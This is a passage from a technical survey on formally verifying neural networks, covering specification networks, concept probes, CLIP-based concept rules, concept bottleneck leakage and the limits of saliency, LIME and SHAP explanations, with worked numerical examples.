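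The first figure also depends heavily on how often right bends appear. On a straighter road, where 1% of frames show a right bend, a characterizer that misses 30% of them has the same γ of 0.3%. A characterizer that always outputs 0 has a γ of 10% on the original road. Since no activations make h output 1, the solver would immediately prove any rule, and the formula would give a 90% guarantee for a proof that covers no right bends.

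At ten frames per second, an hour of driving produces 36,000 frames. With the original numbers, 3,600 of them show right bends and the characterizer misses 108. Consecutive frames look alike, so the misses are likely to come in runs. The car could probably recover from a single bad waypoint at the next frame, but 108 consecutive frames would last almost 11 seconds.

The network may still steer correctly on frames the proof does not cover. However, the characterizer and the steering output depend on the same activations. If an unusual bend barely affects the activations at layer l, the characterizer may miss it for the same reason that the network steers wrongly.

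### Specification networks

A classifier that reads the image directly has less of this weakness. Xie, Kersting and Neider call such classifiers specification networks in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), and use them as "proxy objects" for properties that are hard to formalise. They recommend training a specification network on different data from the network under verification, and preferably using a different architecture, so that the two don't make the same systematic errors. They also suggest that regulators or inspection bodies, such as Germany's TÜV, could supply these networks.

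Their assertion language, NESAL, borrows its form from Hoare logic, a standard way of stating what a program must do. A property has a condition on the inputs, a list of networks to run, and a condition that must hold afterwards. For a driving network f and a stop-sign detector g, one property is

{x₁ = x₂} y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← g(x₂) {y₂ = yes → y₁ = decelerate}.

Both networks receive the same image, and if g detects a stop sign, f must output "decelerate".

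To check a property, Xie and colleagues turn it into an ordinary constraint problem. Every neuron in both networks becomes a variable, and a constraint sets that variable to the neuron's weighted sum followed by its ReLU. They add the input condition and the negation of the final condition, and a solver looks for values that satisfy everything at once. If there are none, the property holds. Otherwise the solution contains an image on which the property fails. (Their correctness theorem has "satisfiable" where the argument requires "unsatisfiable".)

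The solver does not need to track which constraints came from which network, so Xie and colleagues could build their tool on Marabou, an existing verifier, without substantially changing its core. The disadvantage compared with the method of Cheng and colleagues is that the solver has to analyse both networks starting from the pixels.

They tested three properties on networks that classify handwritten digits and German traffic signs:

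| Property | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| If g detects class c, f outputs class c | Counterexamples, one timeout | Proved |
| If g finds the image typical of the data and f outputs class c, f is confident | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |
| The outputs of f and g differ by at most ε | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |

Combining ten classes, various thresholds and five sets of networks gave 2,200 verification tasks, of which 50 ended in a proof. The networks were tiny, with at most three hidden layers of 35 neurons, and the traffic sign images measured 16 by 16 pixels. Each task had a time limit of 30 minutes on a dual-core processor. The experiments show that the method works with existing solvers, but they don't show that it could handle a network that drives a car.

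Xie and colleagues attribute the many counterexamples to not having trained the networks to satisfy any of the properties, and the 50 proofs to the low resolution of the traffic signs. Some of the proofs may instead be empty. If g never outputs "yes", the first property holds whatever f does, and the paper does not report how accurate the specification networks were. A second query to the solver could rule out an entirely empty proof by finding an image on which g outputs "yes".

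A counterexample to the first property shows only that f and g disagree. Someone has to look at the image to decide which is wrong, and if the image is random noise, neither answer is right. The second property reduces this problem by making g an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. A large reconstruction error suggests that the image is unlike the training data, so the property applies only to images with a small error. When Xie and colleagues dropped this condition for the digits, none of the counterexamples they found looked close to the original data. They judged the counterexamples found with the condition much more meaningful.

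### Later tools for properties of several networks

Until recently, VNN-LIB, the field's standard specification language, could refer to only one network (*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, 2025). *The CAISAR Platform* works around this limit by merging all the networks in a property, and some of the arithmetic between them, into one large network that existing verifiers accept. The merged problems were hard to solve in its tests. For a property of two networks run in sequence, one verifier reported that the property did not hold and two others timed out after an hour. Every verifier timed out on the property that two networks' outputs differ by at most 0.125.

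Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, removed the restriction from the language. They cite neither Cheng and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues, but the new version suits both methods. A query can give several networks the same input, as specification networks require, and it can name the values at a hidden layer, so an engineer can feed them to a characterizer. The networks no longer need to be merged into one file. Roy and colleagues consider this an advantage partly because a merged file is not the one that runs in the product.

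Verification tools do not yet fully support the new language, VNN-LIB 2.0. In the 2026 verification competition, every benchmark in the main track had a version in this language. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools could handle most of these versions, and fell back on the old format for constructs they did not support.

Other researchers have changed the method itself. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) criticises the language of Xie and colleagues for its limited logic and lack of probabilities. It combines neural networks with more general symbolic reasoning, and uses bounds instead of exact solving to handle larger inputs and networks. *Prophecy* (2025) describes a tool that infers formal properties from neuron activations. The tool can also calculate how much in-distribution data falls inside the regions it has proofs for. This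 figure would be just as useful for a proof based on a characterizer.

### Who verifies the classifier?

An objection to both methods is that the proof about f depends on a classifier that recognises right bends, and this classifier cannot be proved correct without a formal definition of a right bend. The methods use a classifier because there is no such definition. A third network to check the classifier would need checking too, and so on.

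In practice, the regress ends with human judgment. Cheng and colleagues assume an oracle, such as a human, who can tell whether any image shows a right bend. People can usually tell, although they may disagree about what counts as "strongly" bending. But they can label only a finite number of images, so their labels support a statistical claim about the classifier rather than a proof.

If the classifier makes no mistakes on about 100 right bends drawn at random, its miss rate is below 3% with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 right bends without a miss. The images must also be independent, so thousands of frames from the same bend add little evidence.

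Engineers could use these labelled images to test the driving network directly. If the network never steers far left on 100 random right bends, its failure rate on right bends is below 3% with 95% confidence, the same bound that the proof and the validated classifier give together. The proof therefore adds little to an estimate of the average failure rate under familiar conditions. However, it rules out failures on every frame that the classifier detects and the monitor accepts, including those with combinations of activations too rare to appear in a test. Engineers can then concentrate on the frames that the classifier misses or the monitor flags. They can also reuse a validated specification network for many driving networks, whereas a characterizer depends on the activations of one network and needs retraining whenever that network changes.

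Statistical validation applies only to conditions like those in the sample. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives error counts for a network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's position and heading from camera images. Across the four states listed, the estimates were correct in 91% of cases in bright scenes but only 39% in dark ones. A classifier validated only in daylight could fail just as badly at night. For changes in visibility, a learned condition is sometimes unnecessary. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) avoids one by blending rendered images of clear and degraded scenes.

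Monitoring can detect some of these changes while the system is running. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) write the conditions for a safety proof as a logical formula over its assumptions. For each assumption, they build a monitor that estimates the probability that the assumption holds, then combine the estimates into one level of confidence in the proof. This covers more than a polyhedron check, because one of the monitored assumptions could be that the classifier is right. But the monitors also need calibrating on data, so trusting them requires further assumptions.

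In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin, Neider and colleagues (2026) accept that learned descriptions of a scene will be uncertain. They want engineers to treat these descriptions as "assurance boundaries rather than unquestionable ground truth". A component that detects a pedestrian should also output its evidence, its uncertainty and the conditions under which it is reliable, and it should report "unknown" when those conditions fail.

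A characterizer could follow this advice by treating doubtful frames as right bends. It would miss fewer bends but raise more false alarms, and the proof would have to cover more activations. In the made-up network, the proof still holds if the threshold on a is lowered from 0.3 to 0.1, because the output is then at least 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. With a threshold of 0, the characterizer would catch the bend it missed earlier, at a = 0 and b = 0.3, but the proof would fail because the network steers far left there.

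## Concepts read from inside the network

The characterizer that Cheng and colleagues trained to detect right-hand bends is one example of a more general technique. Engineers read concepts from a network's activations and use those concepts to write rules about the network.

### Readable, used and correctly named

The activations at one layer form a vector. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the concept as present if the total exceeds a threshold. Researchers fit the weights to examples with and without the concept, leaving the network unchanged. The weights also form a vector, which gives the concept's direction. Moving the activations in that direction raises the total. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, calls this vector the concept embedding.

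An accurate probe shows that a concept can be read from the activations, but not that the network uses the concept or that the probe detects what people mean by its name. For example, the made-up steering network from the previous section, whose output is 2a − b, could have a third neuron c that equals 1 on every labelled image of a wet road and 0 on every labelled image of a dry one. A probe on c would separate the two groups perfectly, but the network would not be using the concept to steer, because c does not affect the output. And if the labelled images show wet roads only at night and dry roads only by day, c may be responding to darkness rather than wetness.

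*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes both problems and adds a third, that a flexible enough probe can score well by exploiting noise. Control tasks help to detect this. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that these tasks assign random labels to words, and that a probe which also learns those labels is probably just memorising.

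*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests whether information that can be read from a network's activations is also used by the network. It starts with a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It then splits the activations into sparse features, components of which only a few are active at a time, and ranks them by how closely they align with the probe's direction and by how strongly the model's answer responds to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Deleting the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. Deleting the probe-only features mainly changed the probe's output, so an engineer who removed them to change the model's behaviour would mostly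 have disabled the probe.

A network can also use information that a probe cannot read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the early layers, the answer depends on the activations at the objects' positions, although probes cannot read the count there. In the final layers, probes can easily read the count at those positions, but the model no longer seems to pass it on to where it forms its answer.

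Deleting a concept is a better test of whether a network uses it than probing is. If the network does its task equally well without the concept, the network did not need it. A drop in performance is harder to interpret, because the deletion may have removed something else as well. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) warns that such a drop does not establish that the concept was important.

Different safety checks rely on different claims about concepts. A monitor for missed pedestrians needs concepts that can be read from the network and are correctly named. The claim that a network labels something a truck because of its wheels also requires that the network use its wheel concept to choose that label.

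### Specifications in terms of wheels and ears

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, wrote specifications for an image classifier using concepts from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, instead of training a probe for each concept. CLIP's image and text encoders produce vectors in the same space, so the vector for a photograph of a truck should point in roughly the same direction as the vector for a caption that mentions wheels. Mangal and colleagues averaged the vectors of many such captions to get a direction for "wheels".

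The basic statement in their language is a strength predicate. For a given image, "wheels > ears" holds if the image's vector is more similar to the wheels direction than to the ears direction, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. Comparing two concepts avoids having to choose a threshold at which a concept counts as present. Engineers can combine predicates with "and", "or" and "not", and with statements about the classifier's output:

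predict(truck) → wheels > ears.

One rule is that if the model outputs "truck", the concept "wheels" must be stronger than the concept "ears". Mangal and colleagues regard such rules as formal explanations, which can be used to check that the model predicts "truck" for the right reasons.

The classifier was a ResNet18, a common image network. It labels 96.73% of test images correctly on RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes. Its last hidden layer has 512 activations. CLIP's vectors also have 512 entries, but the two sets of numbers don't correspond directly. Mangal and colleagues therefore fitted an affine map, z = Mw + d, from the ResNet's activations w to a vector z in CLIP's space. They chose the matrix M and the vector d to bring z as close as possible, on average, to CLIP's own vector for the same training image. On test images the map had an R² of 0.786, so it left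 about a fifth of the variation in CLIP's vectors unexplained.

The concepts came from the 18 attributes labeled in RIVAL10. An attribute counted as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. Trucks have six relevant attributes and twelve irrelevant ones. Pairing each relevant attribute with each irrelevant one gives 72 predicates for trucks and 522 across all ten classes.

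To check that the concept scores made sense, Mangal and colleagues measured how often test images of each class satisfied the predicates for that class. The rates for trucks were high, except for predicates involving "text". High rates are weak evidence that the concept directions are named correctly, because nearly all trucks would still satisfy wheels > ears if the "wheels" direction represented "vehicle" instead. A sharper test would use images of trucks with their wheels hidden, which can be made using the labels and outlines in RIVAL10.

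### Reducing the check to a linear program

A direct proof would have to analyse the whole ResNet. Mangal and colleagues avoid this by splitting it into an encoder, which turns an image into the 512 activations, and a head, which turns the activations into class scores. Both the label and the concept scores depend on the image only through the activations. A specification therefore holds for every image in an input scope B exactly when it holds for every activation vector that the encoder produces from B (their Theorem 1). The solver then doesn't have to analyse the ResNet's encoder or CLIP's.

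The head here is a single linear layer, so a violation of the truck rule is a vector w that meets four conditions:

1. Each of the 512 activations lies between a lower and an upper limit.
2. The head scores "truck" at least as high as each of the other nine classes.
3. z = Mw + d.
4. z is more similar to the ears direction than to the wheels direction.

The first three conditions are linear. The fourth compares two cosines, and it becomes linear because both sides are divided by the length of z, which cancels. A solver can then find the largest amount ε by which ears outweigh wheels. If ε cannot be positive, the rule holds throughout the region. Checking each rule took at most a few seconds.

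The computation is easy because condition 1 replaces the activations that real images produce with a box. Like the box that Cheng and colleagues often found too loose, this one can contain points that no image produces. Suppose a classifier has two activations, w₁ for wheels and w₂ for ears, and outputs "truck" whenever 3w₁ is at least w₂. Three truck images produce (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2), so w₁ exceeds w₂ by 1 in each. The box around them runs from 1 to 3 for w₁ and from 0 to 2 for w₂. It contains (1, 2), where the output is still "truck" but w₂ exceeds w₁. The solver reports a violation at this point, although there may be no image that produces it.

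The box can also miss real violations. A new truck image with activations (0.5, 1) breaks the rule but lies outside the box, so even a successful proof would not cover it. With 512 activations, false violations are far harder to avoid, because the box has 2⁵¹² corners and at most a few thousand images determine its sides.

### Proofs about single inputs

Mangal and colleagues tested only predicates that held on more than 95% of the training images, and reported results for trucks and cars. They tried three kinds of box. The first surrounded the activations of all images the network assigned to the class, and the second surrounded the activations of only those images it classified correctly. For the third, they grouped images that produced the same pattern of active neurons and drew a separate box around each group, which gave 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars.

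The largest violation was smaller in the second box than in the first for every specification. Mangal and colleagues expected this because a network should satisfy more of the rules on images it classifies correctly. But the second box lies inside the first, so its largest violation could not have been greater, even if correct classification had nothing to do with the concepts.

The third kind of box generally had even smaller violations, and different boxes satisfied different rules. Every rule held in three of the 21 boxes, but each of those three contained a single input, because the lower and upper limits were equal for all 512 activations. Proving a rule over such a box is the same as evaluating it on one image. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, much like local robustness.

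They also ran the check on CLIP itself, using boxes centred on the average activations for a class. The solver found a counterexample to every rule, even when the box extended only a quarter of a standard deviation in each direction. CLIP may be at fault, or the boxes may include too much, and there is no way to tell which from this experiment.

Mangal and colleagues ranked the rules that failed by ε. For trucks, "rectangular > patterned" had the smallest violation, and they take this as a sign that the rule probably holds when the network predicts "truck". However, ε measures the size of the worst violation in the box, not how common violations are. It also grows with the length of z, because that length cancels out of condition 4.

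A successful proof may still reveal little about how the head works. If wheels outweigh ears at every point in the box, the rule holds whatever the head does. Running the solver again without condition 2 would identify such cases. If violations then appear, the head's weights were excluding them, which is some evidence that its decision is tied to the concepts.

Mangal and colleagues say the main limitation is that the verification is sound only relative to the concept map, the function that assigns each image a score for each concept. The solver proves a statement about two directions in a 512-dimensional space, and the method assumes that these directions represent the concepts "wheels" and "ears". They therefore verify only concepts that CLIP represents well, and expect larger models to represent more concepts well.

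CLIP's concepts do not always match human ones. In *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026) grouped classes by the similarity of their vectors in 13 CLIP-type models. The groupings from image encoders matched human taxonomies less well than those from text encoders. One image encoder put birds and deer together in a group whose closest name was "avifaunal", which means relating to bird life.

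### Using the same map to find faults

The affine map's output also sometimes differs from CLIP's. In one example from Mangal and colleagues, the ResNet labels a photograph of a plane as a ship. CLIP labels the photograph a plane when given the image itself, but a ship when given the ResNet's mapped activations. They conclude that the two models' representations are not "faithfully aligned", meaning that the mapped vector does not always equal CLIP's own.

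A year later, *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025), which has several of the same authors, interpreted this kind of disagreement as a fault in the ResNet's encoder. Hu and colleagues assume that the map is good and accurately translates the ResNet's mistake, but a bad map would also produce the wrong label.

They applied this idea to the 163 test images that the ResNet misclassified, 145 of which CLIP labelled correctly. If CLIP got the label wrong from the mapped activations, they blamed the encoder. If CLIP got it right, the activations apparently contained the necessary information, so they blamed the head. To test the method, they randomised some of the network's weights and looked at where it placed the resulting errors:

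| Weights randomised | Encoder errors | Head errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 84 |
| In every convolutional layer of the encoder | 4,271 | 405 |
| In the head | 101 | 4,571 |
| In one block of the encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 |

The method located the damage correctly in the second and third rows. In the last row, it attributed 72% of the errors to the head, although the damage was in the encoder.

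Hu and colleagues also built a runtime monitor that evaluates every concept comparison for a new image and checks whether the pattern looks more like those of correctly classified or misclassified images. Their paper's introduction reports that it detects misclassifications with about 80% accuracy. The results by class range from 50% to 100%, but the row for all classes together gives 16.3%, which cannot be an average of the others. The test included only about 40 misclassified images, roughly four per class, so none of these rates is precise.

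If the overall row is right, the monitor also accepts 95.1% of correct classifications. On the full test set of about 5,000 images, it would then catch about 27 of the 163 errors and raise about 237 false alarms. Comparing the ResNet's label with CLIP's would catch at least 145 errors, the ones where CLIP's label is correct. Hu and colleagues rule out this comparison because CLIP needs too much computation to run alongside the network, whereas the map is a single linear layer.

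### Checking rules with fuzzy logic

A concept that can be read from inside a network but is not reflected in its output can be a warning sign. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, used such mismatches to look for people that an object detector had missed. They attached probes for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles to the intermediate layers of two detectors, Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet D1. They then applied the rule that any pixel belonging to a body part must also belong to a person. If a probe finds an arm where the detector reports no person, the detector may have missed someone.

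The probes and detectors give scores between 0 and 1, which fuzzy logic can use directly as degrees of truth. In one version, "A implies B" has the truth value 1 − a + ab, where a and b are the truth values of A and B. If a pixel scores 0.9 for "arm" and 0.2 for "person", the rule "arm implies person" has a truth value of 0.28, and the alarm value is 1 − 0.28 = 0.72. Ordinary logic would first round the scores to 1 and 0, so it would treat this pixel the same as one with scores of 0.6 and 0.4.

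Fuzzy logic with calibrated scores performed only slightly better than ordinary logic. For EfficientDet, an image with a missed person received a higher alarm value than an image without one about 70% of the time, compared with 67% for ordinary logic and 50% for guessing. For Mask R-CNN, the figures were 63% with fuzzy logic and 62% with ordinary logic.

Schwalbe and colleagues also report that the EfficientDet monitor can catch at least 98% of faulty images while at least 60% of its alarms are correct. A monitor that flagged every image would catch all the faulty ones, and its share of correct alarms would equal the share of faulty images. They give that share as 27.7% but do not say for which detector, so it is hard to tell how much the monitor improves on flagging every image.

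The probes were imprecise too. Their masks overlapped the labelled body parts by 14% to 44%, measured as shared area divided by combined area. Schwalbe and colleagues caution that a broken rule does not always indicate an error. Mask R-CNN, for example, seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets. They also warn that rules about anatomy, such as one requiring every person to have certain visible limbs, can carry human bias, fit some people badly and lead to unfair safety guarantees.

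This method evaluates rules on the images it receives. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose searching for images that break the rules. A standard adversarial attack looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its label, while theirs looks for the smallest change that breaks a rule such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign". The altered image must still score as red and octagonal but lose the label "stop sign". Existing attack methods can follow the rule's gradient because fuzzy logic turns the rule into a mostly smooth formula.

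Dankworth and Schwalbe attach each probe to whichever layer suits its concept. They criticise Mangal and colleagues for using a single late layer, where simple visual concepts may be only weakly represented, and for relying on CLIP, which may not distinguish similar terms such as "circle" and "octagon".

They prove that the failure outputs under their attack are a subset of those under a standard attack, since a failure must also satisfy the concept conditions. They expect this to make the search more efficient, but having fewer possible failures can also make one harder to find, and their short position paper has no experiments. A successful attack also may not reveal a fault in the network. If the change turns the sign grey and the "red" probe still responds, the probe is wrong and the network may be right to drop the label.

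### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

All these methods add concepts to a network that may reach its decision without them. A concept bottleneck model has to use its concepts, because its first part, f, turns the image into a score for each concept, and its second part, g, predicts the label from those scores alone. The usual training objective is to minimise the error on the labels plus a constant times the error on the concepts (Sinha and Zhang, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*).

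This makes rules about g easy to prove. With 18 yes-or-no concepts, g has only 262,144 possible inputs, so a computer can check the rule "no wheels, no truck" on every one. The proof applies to real trucks only if the "wheels" score depends on wheels alone, and training does not guarantee that.

The best-known failure is leakage, in which the concept scores carry information about the label that the concepts do not contain. Suppose a model must tell trucks from cars, and its only concept is "wheels". Both have wheels, so the concept should be useless. But if f learns to output 0.9 for trucks and 0.7 for cars, g can separate them perfectly with a threshold of 0.8. Both scores round to "yes", so the concept predictions look correct. If an engineer then corrects a car's score from 0.7 to 1 because it plainly has wheels, g will classify the car as a truck.

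*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage similarly, by replacing the model's concept scores with the true values. If g relies on what the concepts mean, its accuracy should stay the same or rise. Accuracy rose for three of the four designs tested and fell sharply for the fourth, a "label-free" model trained without human concept labels.

Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 before they reach g would stop the leak in the example. However, f can still pass on information about the label by setting an unrelated concept to the wrong value, although the concept error in the training objective penalises this. According to Sinha and Zhang's survey, rounded concepts leak significantly more than unrounded ones, but a 2026 design described below rounds concepts to avoid leakage.

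Another remedy is to train f on the concepts first and g afterwards, so that the labels cannot influence the concept scores. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) calls this a "zero-leakage protocol" and reports 72% accuracy on a dataset of bird species using only 16 concepts. But a wheel detector trained without class labels might still score trucks higher than cars because trucks have bigger wheels. If g receives unrounded scores, it can learn to use this difference to tell trucks from cars.

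Stopping leakage also does not ensure that the concept names are correct. Sinha and Zhang describe a study in which researchers covered the part of an image that showed a concept, and bottleneck models still output a value for it. A model can infer a beak from the rest of the bird. This works on ordinary birds, but a rule about beaks would then depend on the rest of the bird rather than on the beak itself.

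### Tying concepts to visible evidence

Several designs from 2026 try to show what each concept refers to. In *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) have the model learn a limited set of prototypes, which are example image parts. The model splits a new image into parts, matches each part to its most similar prototype and copies that prototype's concept values, rounded to yes or no. A person can go through the prototypes and check, for example, that the one marked "blond hair" shows blond hair. The model recomputes its internal description of each prototype from the picture, so the description can contain only information that is in the picture.

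Concept accuracy was slightly lower than an ordinary bottleneck's on photographs of celebrities (78.5% compared with 81.3%) and about equal on birds. The table also makes errors easy to correct. When the model was trained on digit images with deliberately wrong concept labels, correcting the bad prototypes by hand raised concept accuracy from 92.8% to 97.8%.

A person inspecting the table cannot tell which new images will match a prototype, because a neural network still computes the similarity. A yellow hat might match the "blond hair" prototype even if the prototype is flawless. On the bird images, the model treated each photograph as a single part, so a prototype could not show which area of the photograph a concept referred to.

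Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, look for that area directly. They build the bottleneck on an image generator, strengthen or weaken one concept in the generator's internal code, and mark the pixels that change. A doctor can then check whether the concept corresponds to the right part of a skin lesion or chest X-ray. Fang and colleagues judge their maps more precise than those of earlier methods, mainly from example images. The average F1 score for predicting the concepts, which accounts for both missed concepts and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 100%, was 63% for skin images and 39% for X-rays, about the same as the best earlier models. The maps can only show where the model locates a concept, and on the X-rays the model was often wrong about whether the concept was present.

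Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, aim for a formal guarantee about the concepts behind each decision. One network selects a few concepts to support the correct label, a second selects concepts to mislead, and a classifier must either decide from the selection alone or decline to answer. If the classifier usually answers correctly from the helpful selection and seldom answers wrongly from the misleading one, a theorem gives a lower bound on how informative the helpful concepts are. Turan and colleagues call resistance to the misleading selection "soundness", but they measure it as a frequency, and it does not mean that a verifier never proves a falsehood. The theorem also depends on two further quantities that, as they acknowledge, cannot in general be estimated from data. It takes the concepts as given, so it does not protect against wrongly named concepts.

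*What You See Is What You Certify* (2026) examines certificates for decisions based on concepts that the model reads from specific regions of an image. When familiar concepts appeared in combinations that did not occur in training, 13.8% of the certificates were wrong. The misread concepts still satisfied the model's background rules about which concepts go together, so checking those rules would not have revealed the errors.

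## Explanations of individual decisions

Reviewers often ask why a network made a particular decision. Many methods score each input feature, such as a pixel or an applicant's income, by how much it mattered to the decision. Newer methods add a proof to the explanation, and language models write out reasons in plain words.

### Saliency, LIME and SHAP on one input

The example network from earlier, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), is small enough to explain by hand. On the unit square it returns 2x₂ if x₁ is at least x₂, and x₁ + x₂ otherwise. At the input (0.6, 0.4) it returns 0.8.

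A basic saliency map is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each feature changes. Near (0.6, 0.4) the output is 2x₂, so the gradient is 0 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. For an image, software computes one such number per pixel and displays the numbers as a picture.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a linear surrogate around one input. It generates altered copies of the input, runs the network on them, gives nearby copies more weight and fits a linear formula to the outputs. Take four copies that differ from the input by 0.4 in each feature: (0.2, 0), (0.2, 0.8), (1, 0) and (1, 0.8). The network returns 0, 1, 0 and 1.6. The copies are equally far from the input, so they get equal weight, and the best fit is

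0.65 + 0.375(x₁ − 0.6) + 1.625(x₂ − 0.4).

The coefficients 0.375 and 1.625 are the explanation. If the copies differed by only 0.1, the coefficients would be 0 and 2, the same as the gradient.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) compares the input with a baseline and divides the difference in output among the features. At the baseline (0, 0) the output is 0. Changing x₁ to 0.6 leaves the output at 0, and then changing x₂ to 0.4 raises it to 0.8. In the opposite order, x₂ raises the output to 0.4 and x₁ adds another 0.4. Averaging over both orders gives x₁ a score of 0.2 and x₂ a score of 0.6. In practice, SHAP usually averages over many baselines from the training data and estimates the result from a sample of cases.

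A related method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The methods give these scores for the same decision:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Meaning of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 2 | Slope at the input |
| LIME, copies 0.1 away | 0 | 2 | Slope of the fitted formula |
| LIME, copies 0.4 away | 0.375 | 1.625 | Slope of the fitted formula |
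| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 0.8 | Share of the rise from 0 to 0.8 |
| SHAP, baseline (0, 0) | 0.2 | 0.6 | Share of the rise from 0 to 0.8 |
| SHAP, baseline (0, 1) | 0.5 | −0.7 | Share of the fall from 1 to 0.8 |

Each score is correct by its own definition, but a reader who wants to know whether x₁ matters could conclude from one row that it doesn't and from the next that it does. In the last row, x₂ has a negative score even though raising x₂ raises the output.

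### What reviewers infer from an explanation

Suppose a network reads chest X-rays, and its saliency map highlights the lung and not the hospital's watermark in the corner. A reviewer who approves the network on this basis reasons as follows:

1. The explanation highlights features that a doctor would use.
2. The explanation reflects what the network used for this decision.
3. The network decides other cases in the same way.
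4. Therefore the network's decision rule is right.

The reviewer has observed only that the explanation looks sensible. Statements 2 and 3 are linking assumptions, and both can fail even in the two-feature example. If x₁ were the brightness of the watermark, lowering it from 0.6 to 0 would reduce the output from 0.8 to 0.4, even though its gradient of 0 suggests that the watermark is irrelevant. At a neighbouring input, (0.3, 0.4), the gradient for x₁ is 1.

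### The randomisation checks of 2018

An explanation that reflects the network's computation should change if the network changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). First, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the saliency maps before and after. Second, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

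Plain gradients passed both checks, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop, which discards negative values during backpropagation, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in an image without using any network.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of the scores became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of the bird in a test photograph was still visible after much more of the network had been randomized. The outline remained because the method multiplies gradients by the input. A reviewer who judged the map by eye could have approved an explanation of a largely random network.

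*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) qualified these findings. It found that the results of the weight check depend on the data, and that Guided Backprop passed when images contained several objects but only one determined the label. Researchers still run the check on new methods, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) did for an image classifier designed to be interpretable. Passing shows only that a map depends on the weights, so the map can still be misleading about the decision.

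### An impossibility result for SHAP and integrated gradients

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* whether scores like these can reveal how the output would respond if a feature changed. Their theorem covers every method with two properties. First, the scores add up to the output minus its average over the baseline, a property they call completeness (unrelated to complete verifiers). Second, if the network's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

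If a network f has a single feature, that feature's score must equal f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline. Raising or lowering f far from x can change this average, and so give the score any value, without altering the network's behaviour near x. A network whose output rises near x can therefore have the same score as one whose output falls there.

A reviewer who uses only the score to tell two such behaviours apart therefore has no guarantee of doing better than chance. The reviewer's worst-case rates of correctly detecting a behaviour and correctly ruling it out add up to at most 1, a total that a coin flip also achieves. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible networks is rich enough to include certain piecewise linear functions, which is true of moderately large ReLU networks.

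Worst cases may be rare among trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets. They tested whether explanations could be used to predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on both tasks. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

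The result matters because people draw these conclusions in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero as meaning that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. Running the example network with x₂ fixed at 0.4 and x₁ varied from 0 to 1 shows that the output rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and then levels off, but none of the scores in the table show this.

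### Where local fidelity is measured

One advantage of LIME over a saliency map is that its linear formula makes predictions, so anyone can measure its fidelity. The measured fidelity depends on which inputs are used. The wider LIME fit above gives 0.65 at (0.6, 0.4), the input it is supposed to explain, while the network outputs 0.8.

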